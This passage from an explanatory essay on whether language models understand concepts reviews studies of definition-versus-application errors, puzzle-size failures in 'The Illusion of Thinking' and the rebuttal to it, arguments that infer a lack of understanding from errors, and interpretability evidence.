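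Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it had to classify examples, produce its own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% at editing them. They classified examples incorrectly about 27.5% of the time, which is reported as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

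These error rates are high for anyone who has just given a correct definition. But a model that had only memorised the wording of the definitions would presumably misclassify about half the time, so these models had learnt more than the wording.

The weak point is the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues treat it as true by definition that a person who answers a keystone correctly can use the concept. But whether a definition is a keystone for people is a factual question. The case of the student who memorised his answers about falling bodies suggests that it often isn't, and plenty of people can explain iambic pentameter and still miscount a line. Some of the examples would also be hard for people. For psychological biases, the models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and their answers were judged against labels from behavioural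 scientists. The models' 27.5% error rate on this task is hard to interpret without the rate for people who can define the biases.

All seven models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these figures do not show how often current models fail. DeepSeek-R1, the only one designed to write out its reasoning before answering, did best at classifying examples but was one of the two worst at editing them.

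### Puzzles with thousands of moves

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for the point at which reasoning models break down. They used puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging blocks.

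"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with counterparts that do not write out long reasoning. The counterparts did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both failed completely on large ones. Near the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limits. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help.

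*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that writing out a long list of moves tests execution rather than problem-solving. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move. When asked instead for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This test was preliminary, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models may have memorised. The comment also notes that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules.

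Long lists are a problem even well below the token limit. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of writing a flawless list is

*p*^(2ⁿ − 1).

If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p* = 0.999, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without an error is 88% for 7 disks, 36% for 10 and less than 2% for 12. Accuracy can therefore collapse even though the model applies the rule equally reliably to every move.

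This cannot be the whole explanation, because models sometimes wrote more than 100 correct Hanoi moves but struggled with other puzzles that have much shorter solutions. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* attributes this to the difference between the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, whereas rearranging blocks requires a search through many possible moves. That seems right, and it means the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The models are still weak at planning, but someone can understand the rules of a puzzle and be bad at solving it.

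### From odd errors to no understanding

Sceptics often use results like these in a simple argument:

1. Anything that understood the concept would not make this error.
2. The model makes this error.
3. Therefore the model does not understand the concept.

Keller and Eisenmann object that it treats understanding as all or nothing, although cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people. They cite *The Illusion of Thinking* as an example, which they read as concluding that reasoning models do not think. In that paper, Shojaee and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than the title suggests. They conclude that the models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise, which is compatible with a limited ability to reason.

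Mancoridis and colleagues have a better argument, because it depends on the pattern of errors, not their number. If two students each get eight out of ten questions right, but one misses the two hardest and the other misses two easy ones in which the teacher changed the names, we have more reason to doubt that the second student understands. But a pattern of errors is weaker evidence against understanding if someone who understands would also be likely to produce it. Suppose that people who have grasped a concept follow a correct definition with a wrong example 5% of the time, and people who have only memorised the definition do so 60% of the time. Then a wrong example multiplies the odds of memorisation by 12. If a machine that had grasped the concept would still fail 40% of the time for other reasons, the same error would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

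Mancoridis and colleagues warn that a model's correct answer on an exam may not mean what it would mean from a person. Someone who accepts this warning cannot consistently interpret a model's mistakes as if a person had made them.

Researchers can investigate an error by removing possible causes one at a time and checking whether it persists. Keller and Eisenmann give an example from research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who cannot see inside wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief. He concluded that language models probably did not have theory of mind. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when they added the implications of these details to the story, for instance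 that people can see what is in a transparent bag. Those errors came from failing to work out what the details implied rather than from failing to reason about beliefs.

By this standard, KataGo's losses to variations of the ring trick are much better evidence of a gap in understanding than a mistake in a list of 4,000 moves, because KataGo lost even after practising on many similar positions. The rhyming example falls in between. GPT-4o could evidently tell that its lines didn't rhyme, so it had the relevant information but did not use it when writing. However, it could not revise what it had written, and a poet with the same restriction would also leave in some lines he knew were bad.

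### What the findings mean for the five accounts

Most of this evidence concerns abilities and internal models.

| Evidence | Ability across varied cases | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Othello network | Good for legal moves, uneven on new tasks | Yes, at least of what legal moves depend on |
| Dallas and Austin | Little, since it concerns one question | Yes, for the link from city to state to capital |
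| Orbit network | Good for new orbits, poor for forces | Not of gravity, but similar networks represent ellipses |
| Definitions and examples | Better than guessing, but unreliable | Only indirect evidence of a poorly connected one |
| Long puzzles | Good up to a certain size | None either way, since a slip can spoil a good method |

The findings from inside the networks also bear on intention, though less directly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have beliefs or intentions, but their standard for implicit beliefs and intentions requires only suitable internal representations that shape the output. The Othello network's representations of the board squares and Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of Texas come close to meeting that standard. Claude's representations of rhyme words also resemble a plan for the end of a line. By their own standard, then, their premise is now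 doubtful. None of these experiments tested for a communicative intention in Grice's sense, which is more demanding.

These methods cannot show whether a system has grounded reference, because that depends on the system's history. The Othello network learnt from games that a program had generated at random, but its activations would have been the same if people had played those games on a physical board. Probes and error rates also give no indication of whether the network has conscious experience.
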